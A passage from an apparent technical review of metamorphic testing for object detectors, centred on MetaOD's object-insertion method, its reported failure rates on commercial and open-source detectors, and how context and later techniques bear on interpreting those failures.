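MetaOD then resizes the cut-out to suit the scene, because a dog taken from a close-up could otherwise appear larger than the cars. The right size depends on the object's distance from the camera as well as its type. On a long street, for example, a car near the camera may be 300 pixels wide and one at the far end only 30.

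### Where to put the object

Wang and Su ran a pilot study on 50 background images to decide where to insert objects. Inserting them at random positions produced 1,454 errors, while inserting them near an existing object without overlapping it produced 2,529, or 74% more. MetaOD therefore inserts objects near existing ones.

The study lists 14,850 synthetic images but does not make clear whether this is the number for each placement strategy or the total for both. If each strategy had 14,850, the error rates were 9.8% for random placement and 17.0% for placement near an object. If the strategies shared them equally, the rates were 19.6% and 34.1%. The first reading is slightly more likely because the images came from 50 photographs, and 14,850 gives 297 per photograph, while half of it gives 148.5. The absolute rates are uncertain by a factor of two, but the comparison between strategies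 holds in either case as long as both used the same number of images. With only 50 photographs, a few scenes that are especially prone to errors could account for many of the errors found.

An inserted object probably causes more errors when it is close to an existing one. Each part of an image usually affects a detector's features less as distance grows, so an object beside a car disturbs the car's features more than one across the street does. The detector may also merge the two objects. Suppose a parked car has a box 100 pixels wide and MetaOD inserts another car of the same size 5 pixels to its right. If the detector draws one box around both, that box is 205 pixels wide, and its IoU with the original box is 100/205, or 0.49. This is just below the PASCAL VOC limit of 0.5, so the original car counts as missed.

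Placing objects where errors are likely is a reasonable way to find faults with few runs. But because MetaOD does this, the share of its images that produce errors can't be used to estimate how often a detector would fail if an extra object appeared at a random spot.

### Moving the object towards the others

After inserting an object, MetaOD moves it towards the centroid of the objects in the scene, which is the average of their positions. For example, if three objects are centred 100, 200 and 480 pixels from the left edge of the image, the centroid is 260 pixels from that edge.

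The search works in the manner of delta debugging, a technique for simplifying an input that makes a program fail. If a file of 1,000 lines crashes a program, delta debugging removes some of the lines and runs the program again. It keeps the shorter file if the program still crashes, and otherwise puts the lines back and tries removing others. In MetaOD, the distance to the centroid takes the place of the length of the file. In outline, the search runs as follows:

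1. Start from a synthetic image on which the detector violates the insertion relation.
2. Calculate the centroid of the objects that the detector found in the background image.
3. Move the inserted object part of the way towards the centroid, for instance half the distance.
4. If the object would now overlap a detected object, reject the new position.
5. Otherwise, make the new image, run the detector and calculate the mAP against the background's output. Accept the position if the mAP is still below 100%, and reject it if not.
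6. After accepting a position, continue from there towards the centroid. After rejecting one, go back to the last accepted position and try a shorter move.
7. Stop when the next move would be too short to matter, and keep the image with the last accepted position.

Suppose the inserted object is 500 pixels from the left edge and the centroid is at 260. The search tries 380, where the detector still misses a cyclist, and accepts it. At 320 the object would cover part of a parked car, so the search rejects that position and tries 350. The detector finds the cyclist there, so the search rejects 350 too. At 365 the detector misses the cyclist again, and the search accepts the position. If each move is half as long as the one before, the search needs about eight moves to narrow a distance of 240 pixels to a single pixel.

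The resulting position is not necessarily the failing one closest to the centroid. The 2018 experiments showed that errors can come and go as an object moves a few pixels, so a closer failing position may lie beyond one where the detector worked correctly. Ordinary delta debugging has the same limitation, since it finds a small failing input but not necessarily the smallest.

### Why the images should look real

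Wang and Su wanted natural-looking images so that developers would take the failures seriously. A detector that misses a cyclist when another car is parked on the street could do the same on the road. A developer could dismiss the failure if the image showed a sofa floating above the traffic lights, because no camera would record such a scene.

Leaving out the inserted object's own detection serves the same purpose. The inserted object may have a ragged outline, the wrong lighting or a missing part, so a detector's failure to recognize it is not necessarily an error. The cyclist's pixels, by contrast, are unchanged. Checking the inserted object would also require a correct label for it, but MetaOD's cut-outs come from YOLACT, which makes mistakes. MetaOD therefore does not check for unstable detection of the inserted object, one of the failures seen in 2018.

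Excluding the inserted object from the comparison does not remove its influence on how the detector reads the rest of the picture. If the object's sharp outline makes the detector miss a cyclist, the error counts as a violation, though a real car in the same place might not have caused it. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) raises this objection to earlier work with synthetic images, arguing that a failure on an image that doesn't look real to a person may not reflect the detector's ability. It proposes reconstructing vehicles in three dimensions and using the photograph's vanishing point to insert them in the right perspective.

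### Measuring naturalness with gradient histograms

Wang and Su supported their claim that MetaOD's images look natural by comparing their gradient histograms with those of real images. A gradient is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. It is close to zero in a clear sky and large along the outline of a car. A gradient histogram records what share of the pixels have weak, medium or strong gradients, and photographs tend to have histograms of a similar shape. The histograms of MetaOD's images and real images overlapped by about 98 to 99%.

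The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two images' shares in each histogram bin. For example, if 70% of the pixels in a real photograph have weak gradients, 20% medium and 10% strong, and the shares in the synthetic one are 69%, 20% and 11%, the overlap is 69% + 20% + 10% = 99%.

A figure this high is easy to reach, because inserting an object leaves most of the picture unchanged. An 80 by 80 pixel object covers 2.1% of a 640 by 480 photograph, and its border affects perhaps another 0.1%. Even if all these pixels moved to different bins, the overlap with the original photograph would be about 98%. A square of random noise would therefore score almost the same as a well-chosen car. The measurement is more informative for large objects. A 200 by 200 pixel object covers 13% of the picture, so noise could lower the overlap to about 87%.

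Even then, the histogram doesn't show where the gradients are, so an upside-down car on a roof contributes the same gradient strengths as a car on the road. Sharp edges around a pasted object also barely change the histogram, because the outline of the 80-pixel object contains only about 320 of the photograph's 307,200 pixels. The histograms therefore don't show whether pasted edges cause some of the errors, which was already a problem with the 2018 experiments. They can rule out damage to the whole picture, such as blurring or heavy compression when the software saves the new file.

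A stricter check would compare only a small window around the inserted object with similar windows from real photographs, or ask people to tell the synthetic images from real ones. Running the measurement on deliberately bad insertions would also show whether the score falls at all.

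## 2019 to 2020: errors reported in commercial and open-source detectors

For MetaOD's main experiment, Wang and Su cut objects out of 1,000 images and inserted them into 500 COCO photographs. They tested four detectors from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and four pretrained models supplied with TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning software. MetaOD made 292,206 synthetic images, and the detectors violated the insertion relation on 38,345 of them, or 13.1%.

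| Detector | Group | Images with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | commercial | 15.6% |
| Google | commercial | 14.7% |
| Microsoft | commercial | 12.2% |
| IBM | commercial | 11.4% |
| SSD MobileNet | open source | 14.0% |
| SSD Inception | open source | 13.7% |
| RCNN ResNet | open source | 10.5% |
| RCNN Inception | open source | 14.0% |

In the open-source names, SSD and RCNN are the detector designs, and MobileNet, Inception and ResNet are the networks that compute the image features. All eight detectors failed on at least 10% of images, so the problem isn't limited to one design or company. The commercial detectors had an average failure rate of about 13.5%, compared with 13% for the open-source ones.

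### Missed and spurious detections

Wang and Su checked failures by hand and found only missed or spurious detections. They reported no class changes like those seen in 2018, possibly because MetaOD never covers a detected object, or because they counted a relabelled object as one missed and one spurious detection.

The total of 38,345 combines missed and spurious detections, which have different consequences. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian it fails to detect, or brake unnecessarily for one that isn't there. The total also undercounts spurious detections, because the mAP criterion does not catch some of them. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues present a later insertion test that checks class, location and recognition separately.

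### Why the percentages do not rank the detectors

MetaOD tested each detector on a different set of images. It makes at least ten synthetic images for every object the detector reports in the background image, so a detector that reports more objects gets more tests, and more of them in crowded scenes. Such a detector also has more boxes that can change.

The commercial services may report many more boxes than a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes. Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects* shows a sample result with six boxes for one photograph: a bicycle, two bicycle wheels, a tire, a picture frame and a door. Only the bicycle belongs to a COCO class. A detector limited to COCO's classes could return one box for the same picture, in which case only one box could disappear after an object is inserted.

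The detectors also have different default confidence thresholds. Amazon's service omits anything below 55% unless the user chooses another value, according to the AWS page *minConfidence*. IBM's default is 70%. If Wang and Su kept the defaults, an object whose score fell from 65% to 60% would have stayed in Amazon's output but never appeared in IBM's.

The differences in the table may mean little, as IBM's result shows. Wang and Su counted IBM's detector as commercial, but IBM offered it in a collection of free and open-source models. The project's description, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists two networks from TensorFlow's collection, SSD with MobileNet (the default) and Faster R-CNN with ResNet. Each closely resembles one of the open-source detectors in the table.

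If Wang and Su used the default model, IBM's 11.4% and SSD MobileNet's 14.0% come from nearly the same network. The 2.6-point gap between them is half the gap between the best and worst of the eight detectors. In that case, different thresholds and test images could account for much of the apparent ranking.

Chance could account for some of the rest. Each detector was tested on about 36,500 images, but these all come from the same 500 photographs, and versions of one photograph tend to fail together. The margin of error is therefore somewhere between about 0.35 points either way, if the images were all independent, and 3 points, if every version of a photograph failed or none did. Amazon's failure rate is 0.9 points higher than Google's, which is weak evidence of any difference.

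### From failing images to an error rate

The 13.1% figure is much higher than the chance that a detector makes a mistake when a new object enters the scene, mainly because of how MetaOD makes its images.

On average, MetaOD made about 73 images per background for each detector. This is consistent with ten images per object, since COCO photographs contain about seven objects each. But a photograph of a street with 20 detected objects yields at least 200 images, while one of a room with two yields 20, so the street counts ten times as much in the final percentage.

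Detectors are also more likely to fail on crowded scenes, because losing a single object counts as a failure. Suppose each object has an independent 2% chance of disappearing from the detector's output after an insertion. With seven objects, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%, almost exactly the reported rate. With two objects it is 4%, and with 20 it is 33%. A detector could therefore fail on 13% of the images while still detecting about 98% of the objects in them.

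MetaOD also made some failing images from other failing images by moving the inserted object closer to the other objects. This relocation produced 9,386 of the 38,345 failures, or 24.5%. Wang and Su report its share as 32.4%, which is 9,386 divided by the 28,959 other failures. They probably calculated how much relocation increased the number of failures and mistakenly reported it as a share of the total.

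Excluding the 9,386 relocated images from both the failures and the total lowers the failure rate from 13.1% to 10.2%. In the remaining images, the inserted objects are still in places chosen to provoke errors. If this placement raised the number of errors by 74%, as it did in the pilot study, random placement would have given a failure rate of about 6%.

This rough estimate is not far from the 4.5% that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured at positions where the inserted object covered nothing. The two studies used different detectors and different definitions of failure, so the agreement may be partly luck. A rate of 6% would still apply only to pasted images. To estimate how often the problem occurs in use, a tester could compare the detections of everything that had not moved in pairs of frames from a fixed camera, taken just before and just after a car parks in view.

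### A score that crosses the threshold

Some violations reveal almost nothing about the inserted object. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds two parked cars in the background image and scores them 0.90 and 0.51. After MetaOD pastes in a dog, the scores are 0.90 and 0.49. MetaOD records a violation because the second car's score is now below the threshold, even though it fell by only 0.02.

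Scores this close to a threshold appear in the providers' own examples. In a sample result in Microsoft's *Object detection (version 4.0)*, two of the four boxes score 0.501 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.002 would remove the first. The lowest score among the six boxes in Google's bicycle photograph is 0.516.

The lost car is still a problem for anyone who uses the output, because a robot that receives no box for the car doesn't receive its score of 0.49 either. But the detector might have lost the car even without the dog. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG, for example, slightly changes pixels all over the picture, which may be enough to move a score by 0.02. If a tester uses the original file of the background image but a newly saved file of the synthetic one, the comparison includes the effect of saving as well as that of the dog.

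Two controls can separate these effects. The first is to save the background image again without inserting anything, using the same settings as for the synthetic image. The second is to paste a plain grey patch where the dog would go, with the dog's outline. The tester then compares what happens to the car:

| Saved again | Grey patch | Dog | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost | lost or found | lost | the score is too close to the threshold for the test to be informative |
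| found | lost | lost | the detector reacts to a change at that spot, whatever the object |
| found | found | lost | something about the dog itself makes the detector lose the car |

The second row would still show a non-local effect, and a developer might well want to fix it. But the pasted edge or the loss of the background pixels underneath could be the cause, so the result wouldn't show that dogs confuse the detector. One extra run of each kind may also give an accidental result, so it is better to save the background image several times at slightly different quality settings. If the detector reports the car in only six of ten copies, the car's absence after the insertion means little, but if it reports the car in all ten, the insertion is a much more likely cause.

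The controls also give a baseline for the whole experiment. For example, if a detector failed on 13% of the images with an inserted object and 5% of the images that were only re-saved, the insertion would account for about 8 percentage points. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how many of the 38,345 violations would have occurred after any small change to the file.

Amazon's service and IBM's detector both let the user choose the minimum confidence, so a tester could also set it to 0.3 and still see the car at 0.49. The tester could then count a car as lost only if its score fell by at least, say, 0.2. This rule would exclude the harmless change from 0.51 to 0.49 but include a fall from 0.90 to 0.45. It would also include a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, which MetaOD's criterion normally misses.

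### A false box in the background output

MetaOD can also report an error when a detector corrects a mistake. Suppose the detector labels a coat on a hook in the background image as a person, with a score of 0.6. After the tester inserts a chair nearby, the score falls to 0.3, the box disappears and MetaOD records a missed detection.

The reverse can also happen. A detector might miss a distant cyclist in the background image, with a score of 0.45, and then report the cyclist at 0.55 after the insertion. The new box looks like a false detection if the tester compares only the two outputs, but the cyclist is in both images.

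False boxes could make up a large share of the losses even if they are a minority of the detections. Suppose 20% of the boxes in the background outputs are false, and a false box is three times as likely to disappear as a correct one because its score tends to be lower. False boxes would then make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of the losses. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tester can't assume that nearly every lost box marked a real object.

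Saving the image again catches some of these cases, since a false box with a low score may disappear then too. But if the detector reports the coat as a person in every copy of the background image and stops only when the chair is inserted, the insertion caused the change, and saving the image again can't show which output is right.

Someone has to look at the picture or use existing labels to tell whether a lost box is a real miss or a correction. MetaOD's backgrounds came from COCO, which already has labels for objects in its 80 classes. A lost box that matches a labelled person is a real miss, and one that matches nothing is probably a correction. The labels don't help with the doors and picture frames that Google's detector reports, because COCO doesn't cover them.

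Checking by eye also takes fairly little work, because a person only has to judge the boxes that changed. A random sample of 200 failing images would be enough to estimate the share of real errors among all 38,345 to within about 7 percentage points. This keeps most of the advantage of metamorphic testing, since nobody has to label the photographs on which the detector passed.

### Limits built into the services

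A commercial service can also drop an object for reasons unrelated to how the detector recognises it. Google Cloud returns at most ten results per image by default. If the service finds ten objects in a street scene and the tester adds a dog, it can't return all eleven. Assuming that it keeps the highest scores, the lowest-scoring of the original ten disappears, even if its own score hasn't changed.

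One inserted object can take several places on the list. In Google's sample photograph, four of the six boxes are for a single bicycle. They mark the whole bicycle, both wheels and a tire, and the tire's box is identical to one wheel's box. Pasting the same bicycle into a scene with ten detected objects could push four of them off the list. If the limit already applied in 2019 and Wang and Su left it at ten, it would have caused some of Google's violations. A tester can avoid this by requesting more results.

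The extra boxes also make it harder to remove the inserted object's own detection. The box around the wheel that Google also labels a tire has an IoU of only 0.21 with the box around the whole bicycle, so removing only boxes with an IoU above 0.5 would leave it in. Because about 98% of the wheel's box lies inside the bicycle's, removing every box that falls mostly within the inserted object's known position would work better.

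Microsoft warns in its documentation for version 4.0 of its service that the detector generally doesn't find objects that cover less than 5% of the image or stand close together. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, 5% is a square of about 124 by 124 pixels, so many distant cars are below the limit. MetaOD places objects close to existing ones, which creates the kind of arrangement Microsoft warns about. If the same limits applied to the version that Wang and Su tested, some of its failures revealed weaknesses the company already knew about. Those failures could still matter to a customer who hadn't read the warning.

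### The four services since 2020

Microsoft has replaced the software that Wang and Su tested. Microsoft's *Archieven met updates* (2023), a Dutch-language list of service changes, gives September 13, 2026 as the retirement date for versions 1.0 to 3.1. Those versions include every general release that Wang and Su could have used, because version 3.2 did not become generally available until April 2021. In 2023 Microsoft built Florence, a large general-purpose vision model, into the service.

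Microsoft also plans to close the rest of its image analysis service and says calls to it will fail after September 25, 2028. For uses other than reading text, analysing faces and comparing images, the company suggests moving to its GPT models or to a service that also uses generative AI.

Amazon still offers its service, Rekognition. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*, two features, for streaming video and for moderating batches of images, closed to new customers on April 30, 2026, but the others are unaffected. AWS's list of services that Amazon is shutting down, *Services in Sunset*, has entries from September 2026 and does not include Rekognition.

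Google's object detection was also still available in 2026. The newest entry in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* dates from December 2024 and concerns the filter for explicit images, not the object detector. Google may still have replaced the 2019 detector before then.

IBM's detector is the easiest of the four to retest in its old version, because anyone can download and run the code, which last changed in May 2023 according to Ecosyste.ms. Testing both of the detector's networks at several thresholds would show how much of the gap between IBM's 11.4% and SSD MobileNet's 14.0% came from the settings.

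No published study is known to have repeated MetaOD's experiment on the current commercial detectors. The summary of MetaIC, a related test in the programme of the 2022 software testing conference ISSTA, mentions systems from Microsoft and IBM, but these write captions for images and don't draw boxes. The percentages for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are therefore historical results and may not describe what customers get today.

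Anyone repeating the experiment would need to record which model processed each image. Since version 3.2, Microsoft's service has used its latest model by default and identified that model in each response. If Microsoft replaced the model between processing the background image and the synthetic one, the two outputs could differ even if the inserted object had no effect.

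## 2019 to 2023: error or legitimate use of context

MetaOD counts it as an error whenever a detector stops detecting an object after an insertion. But an object's surroundings help show what it is, so a detector that uses them may be right to change its output when the scene changes. For example, a grey smudge is more likely to be a computer mouse if it is beside a keyboard than if it is on a pavement. People also use surroundings to identify partly hidden objects, according to the review *Context in object detection* (2025).

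The opposing argument is that a detector should keep reporting an object in plain view when another object appears. A dog across the street, for example, is no reason to stop reporting a woman in full view on the pavement. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different objects, because surroundings help a great deal in detecting objects that are hard to see and very little when the object is easy to see.

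### How much the surroundings help

Hu and Ramanan (2016), in *Finding Tiny Faces*, trained networks to find faces of a fixed size and varied how much of the surrounding image each network could use. Adding surroundings improved accuracy by 18.9% for faces of 25 by 20 pixels, but by only 1.5% for faces of 250 by 200. For the small faces, extra surroundings helped up to a window of about 300 by 300 pixels, where the face fills less than 1% of the window. A window of that size also cut people's errors by 20% in telling small faces from the detector's false alarms.

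The effect on people is even larger for everyday objects. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. When people could see only what was inside the object's box, they named 14% of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) correctly. When they could see the whole photograph, they named about 66% correctly, 4.7 times as many. For the largest objects (224 to 288 pixels), seeing the whole photograph raised accuracy only from 67% to about 74%. This task is easier than detection because the mark shows where the object is.

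Blur has a similar effect to small size. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) notes that when an object is hard to see, its surroundings can sometimes be more useful than the object itself. It gives the example of PyramidBox, a detector that uses the surroundings of small, blurred faces to find them.

Detectors show the same dependence on size. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* reports the AP of Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs with more and more of the surroundings removed:

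| Test images | Small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels) | Large objects (over 96 × 96 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 21.5 | 46.6 |
| Background removed, all objects kept | 17.5 | 48.6 |
| One object alone on white | 7.5 | 49.9 |

For small objects, most of the drop came when the other objects disappeared, which suggests that neighbouring objects are useful evidence. The last row exaggerates this somewhat because it has a separate picture for each object, which gives the detector many more pictures in which to make false detections. Large objects did slightly better without any surroundings.

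The same study trained a network to name COCO objects whose positions were given. The network named 69.7% correctly from the surroundings with the object hidden, and 86.7% from the object alone. With both, the best result was 87.7%. So the surroundings contain a lot of information about what an object is, but they add little once the object is visible.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, asked how much a detector could gain from perfect knowledge of the other objects in the picture. They took Faster R-CNN's boxes on COCO and calculated the highest AP that any rescoring with this knowledge could reach. The possible gain was 5.5 points for suitcases and 1.6 for cats. For suitcases, the most useful fact was the presence of another suitcase. For an SSD detector on KITTI road scenes, the possible gain was 0.7 points for cars,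 1.6 for cyclists and 1.8 for pedestrians.

These figures understate the total value of context, because both detectors already used some of the surroundings. But they suggest that a new object in a street should not often change what a good detector reports about the cars and pedestrians already there.

Actual gains have often been small too. Barnea and Ben-Shahar surveyed 12 papers that added context to a detector and found that most methods gained less than 2 points for most kinds of object, and some lost accuracy. Researchers still pursue the idea. *Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that current detectors neglect the background and presents a variant of DETR designed to use more of it.

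### Weak and strong visual evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, explains why context should matter for some objects and not others. In terms of odds, it says:

odds that a person is there = odds given the surroundings × strength of the evidence in the person's own pixels

Suppose a photograph shows an upright shape beside a road, and the surroundings alone give odds of 1 to 1 that it is a person. A tester then pastes a car next to the shape. The car gives the scene a scale, and the shape now appears to be only as tall as the car's door handle. It could be a child, but a bollard is more likely, so the odds of a person given the surroundings fall to 1 to 4.

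| Evidence in the shape's own pixels | Probability of a person before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred shape, 2 to 1 in favour of a person | 67% | 33% |
| Clear view, 1,000 to 1 in favour of a person | 99.9% | 99.6% |

With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that followed this rule exactly would drop the blurred shape. This would violate the insertion relation, even though the detector had used the evidence correctly. The pasted car may give a false scale, but the picture is the detector's only evidence. In the clear view, however, the car would have to cut the odds to less than a thousandth of their former value before the probability fell below 50%, and no ordinary object across the street is evidence that strong.

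The relation can therefore fairly rule out the loss of a clearly visible object, but not a change in confidence about an ambiguous one, even if the change pushes the score across the threshold. The same applies to spurious detections. A detector should not report a bench on a well-lit bare wall, but it may reasonably start to label a dark blur as a bench when the scene around it changes. Engineers may still want to know about unstable detections of ambiguous objects, since a car that brakes for a shape in one frame and ignores it in the next is a problem whatever the cause.

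Confidence scores are a poor way to distinguish errors from legitimate use of context. They are not true probabilities, and a high score may come from the surroundings. A better check is to show people only the contents of the box and ask what the object is. The detector can't replace people in this check because it performs poorly on isolated crops. Faster R-CNN's AP for large objects fell from 46.6 to 18.7 when it received only the crop.

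Real detectors don't seem to treat context simply as weak evidence, because an unusual background can make them miss an object completely instead of only lowering its score a little. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects onto the least suitable backgrounds, the share of objects with any matching box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%. Where a matching box existed both before and after the move, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. That average excludes objects the detector lost completely, so it understates the overall loss of confidence.

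### Changing everything except the object

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, considered even a correct detection unreliable if it depended on anything outside the object. They tested for this with two relations. Changing the rest of the image should leave the detection of an object much the same, and removing the object should change it. The insertion relation is a mild version of the first, since an insertion alters only a small part of the surroundings.

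Unlike MetaOD, the test needs labels, because it has to separate the object from everything else. For each correct detection, Tian and colleagues kept the object and changed the rest of the image in 25 ways. They pasted the object onto 12 new backgrounds, repeated this with smoother blending, and turned its original surroundings grey. They also removed the object in 13 ways, such as filling its outline with a single colour or using software that fills a hole to match its surroundings.

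They then gave each detection an object-relevancy score. Let IoU be the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled object in the original picture, and IoU′ the overlap after the change. The two kinds of test image contribute

- object kept: 1 − max(0, IoU − IoU′) / IoU if the class stays the same, and 0 if it changes
- object removed: max(0, IoU − IoU′) / IoU

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the mean of two averages, one for each kind of test image. Suppose a box overlaps a car by 0.8 in the original image and by 0.6 on a new background. The value for that test image is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the box disappears when the car is removed, the value for that test image is 1. With only these two test images, the score would be (0.75 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.88.

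Tian and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or less as low. A detection that disappears on every new background and when the object is removed gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If it instead survives on half the backgrounds, it gets 0.75, which is not low. A low score therefore indicates a serious failure, at least when the removal images work as intended.

Ten detection models, all convolutional, had these shares of low scores among their correct detections:

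| Detector and feature network | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| SSD, MobileNet | not tested | 21.5% |
| SSD, VGG-16 | not tested | 14.4% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 29.1% | 17.4% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 15.1% | 8.5% |

Across all ten models, 20,636 of 105,742 correct detections (19.5%) scored low. YOLOv3 had about half as many low scores when its feature network was Darknet-53 as when it was MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The 28.3% for Faster R-CNN is less reliable than the other figures because it comes from only 918 detections, while the other models on the same photographs had 8,063 to 10,708. Tian and colleagues don't explain the difference.

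The 19.5% figure can't be read as an error rate because the results are not broken down by object size and may include many small objects, for which using the surroundings is reasonable. Some removal images are also flawed. Filling a car's outline with red leaves the car's shape visible, so a detector that still reports a car may be using that shape. People checked whether low scores indicated a real problem, but only for models that classify whole images. The title of the later journal version, accepted in 2021, mentions only image classification.

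### Noise on the far side of the picture

Tian and colleagues changed the surroundings right up to the object's edge, so their results are weak evidence about the effects of distant changes. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) tested distant changes directly, using an automatic search to find faint noise that disrupted the detections as much as possible while staying far from every detected object. In the main experiment, they added noise only to the right half of each image and looked for changes in the detections on the left.

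One study trained 25 YOLOv5 models and 25 DETR models, each from a different random starting point, and tested them on 16 KITTI images. In both designs, noise on the right side of an image could change the detections on the left. Boxes changed size, some objects were no longer detected, and the models detected objects that didn't exist. Some changes were improvements, where the detector dropped a false box or found an object it had missed.

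DETR was more susceptible than YOLOv5, as weaker noise did more damage to its output. In one street photograph, visible noise didn't change YOLOv5's detections on the other side of the image, while much fainter noise shrank DETR's box around a car. Doan and colleagues present the comparison as a plot with examples and don't say how often either design lost an object.

The paper proposes that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from any two regions of an image. This is plausible, and training 25 models of each design makes it unlikely that the difference came from one lucky or unlucky training run. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because DETR and YOLOv5 differ in many other ways, including how they are trained and how they produce boxes. A stronger test would restrict attention to nearby regions in one detector,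 leave everything else unchanged and repeat the search.

Noise found by a search is also very different from an ordinary pasted object, because the search compares thousands of patterns and keeps the most damaging. If one pattern in 5,000 made a detector miss a car, a single random pattern would have a 0.02% chance of doing so, but even a blind search through 10,000 patterns would have an 86% chance of finding one that did. The study therefore shows that distant pixels can change a detection, but it doesn't show that a dog or a parked car is likely to do so. MetaOD also searches for failures, but it only chooses and moves whole objects, which gives it far less freedom than changing individual pixels.

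### Current transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison on current detectors. The closest recent measurements change much more than one distant object, and they give a mixed answer on whether transformers are still more susceptible. Zlotnikov and colleagues' background experiment included two convolutional detectors and three transformers:

| Detector | Design | AP kept on new backgrounds | Increase in missed objects |
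|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | convolutional | 93% | 159% |
| Faster R-CNN | convolutional | 89% | 227% |
| D-FINE | transformer | 87% | 152% |
| Deformable DETR | transformer | 81% | 90% |
| RF-DETR | transformer | 78% | 184% |

The convolutional detectors kept more of their AP, which agrees with the 2022 finding, but Faster R-CNN had the largest percentage increase in missed objects and Deformable DETR the smallest. Neither measure shows which design is more robust. The increases are relative to each detector's own starting point, so a detector that goes from 2 misses to 6 has an increase of 200%, while one that goes from 10 to 19 has an increase of only 90% despite missing more objects.

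The explanation based on attention may also apply less well to newer transformers. DETR's attention covers every position in its feature grid, while Deformable DETR reads only a few selected points for each object. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers expected such changes to make detectors less dependent on context, and tests whether they did.

Gairola and colleagues compared COCO photographs in which an object appears with its usual companions to others in which it appears with unusual ones. They measured how usual a pair of classes is with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

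NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. NPMI is 0 if the classes appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other. For example, suppose toasters appear in 2% of photographs, microwaves in 5% and both in 1%. By chance, both would appear in 0.1%. The pair is ten times as common as that, so its NPMI is log 10 / −log 0.01 = 0.5.

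Every family of models tested, including open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt names, did worse when objects appeared in unusual combinations, by 5.4 to 11 points. Co-DINO, a transformer detector, had the smallest gap, and OpenCLIP, which classifies images and doesn't draw boxes, had the largest. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Current models, including transformers, therefore still depend on context. But the comparison uses different photographs for the two conditions, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone adds an object to a given scene.

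Two other studies did edit single objects, but neither settles the question. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes adding generated objects to street scenes and measuring whether two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, found them. It did not measure whether the detectors still found the other objects. In *MObI* (2025), researchers replaced one object in a driving scene with a generated version of the same object, and the detector's boxes around untouched objects stayed almost identical in the examples shown. However, that is about the mildest edit possible, and the detector also used lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

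The 2022 finding has therefore been shown only for DETR and YOLOv5 under optimised noise. To test whether it holds for current detectors and ordinary objects, researchers could run detectors of both designs on the same photographs with the same objects inserted, using re-saved copies of the photographs as a control. They would count a lost detection only if people can identify the object from the box alone, and group the losses by distance from the inserted object.

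## 2020 to 2026: later ways of inserting, removing and generating objects

If an inserted car has no shadow and hovers slightly above the road, a developer can dismiss the detector's failure to find a cyclist in the same image. The cyclist's pixels come from a real photograph, but the detector may have reacted to something no camera would record. MetaOD chose cut-outs that suited the scene and measured how natural its images were, but that measurement would hardly have distinguished a car from a square of noise.

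Researchers have mostly tried to answer this objection by making the images more convincing. They have placed vehicles in the right perspective, removed objects instead of adding them, and used generative models that draw a new object together with its shadow. The surest answer would be to park a real car where the pasted one was, photograph the street again and check whether the detector still misses the cyclist, but that takes a lot of work and requires the same light and traffic.

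### Placing vehicles in perspective

A pasted car often looks wrong because its size doesn't fit its position. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction*, a student competition entry at the 2021 software engineering conference ICSE, addresses this with the vanishing point. This is the point in a photograph where parallel lines along the road, such as kerbs and lane markings, appear to meet.

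On a flat road with a level camera, the vanishing point lies on the horizon, and the correct size follows from a standard formula:

height in pixels = real height × (pixels from the horizon down to the wheels) / camera height

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car is 1.5 metres tall. If the car's wheels touch the road 100 pixels below the horizon, the car should be 100 pixels tall. Further away, where the wheels are 30 pixels below the horizon, it should be 30 pixels tall. A bus 3 metres tall would be twice as tall in the image at each position.

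The vanishing point also gives the car's direction, because the long edges of a car parked along the road should point towards it. A three-dimensional model can be turned to match this direction, unlike a flat cut-out.

Even with correct perspective, the inserted car has no shadow and may be lit from the wrong side. The competition abstract lists 500 driving photographs from the Apollo dataset as test material but gives no failure rates, so it's unclear whether better placement changes the number of violations.

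### Removing and replacing objects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, made their test images by taking an object out of a photograph. In the notation used for MetaOD, the natural relation for such a test is

D(i′) = D(i) − {t}

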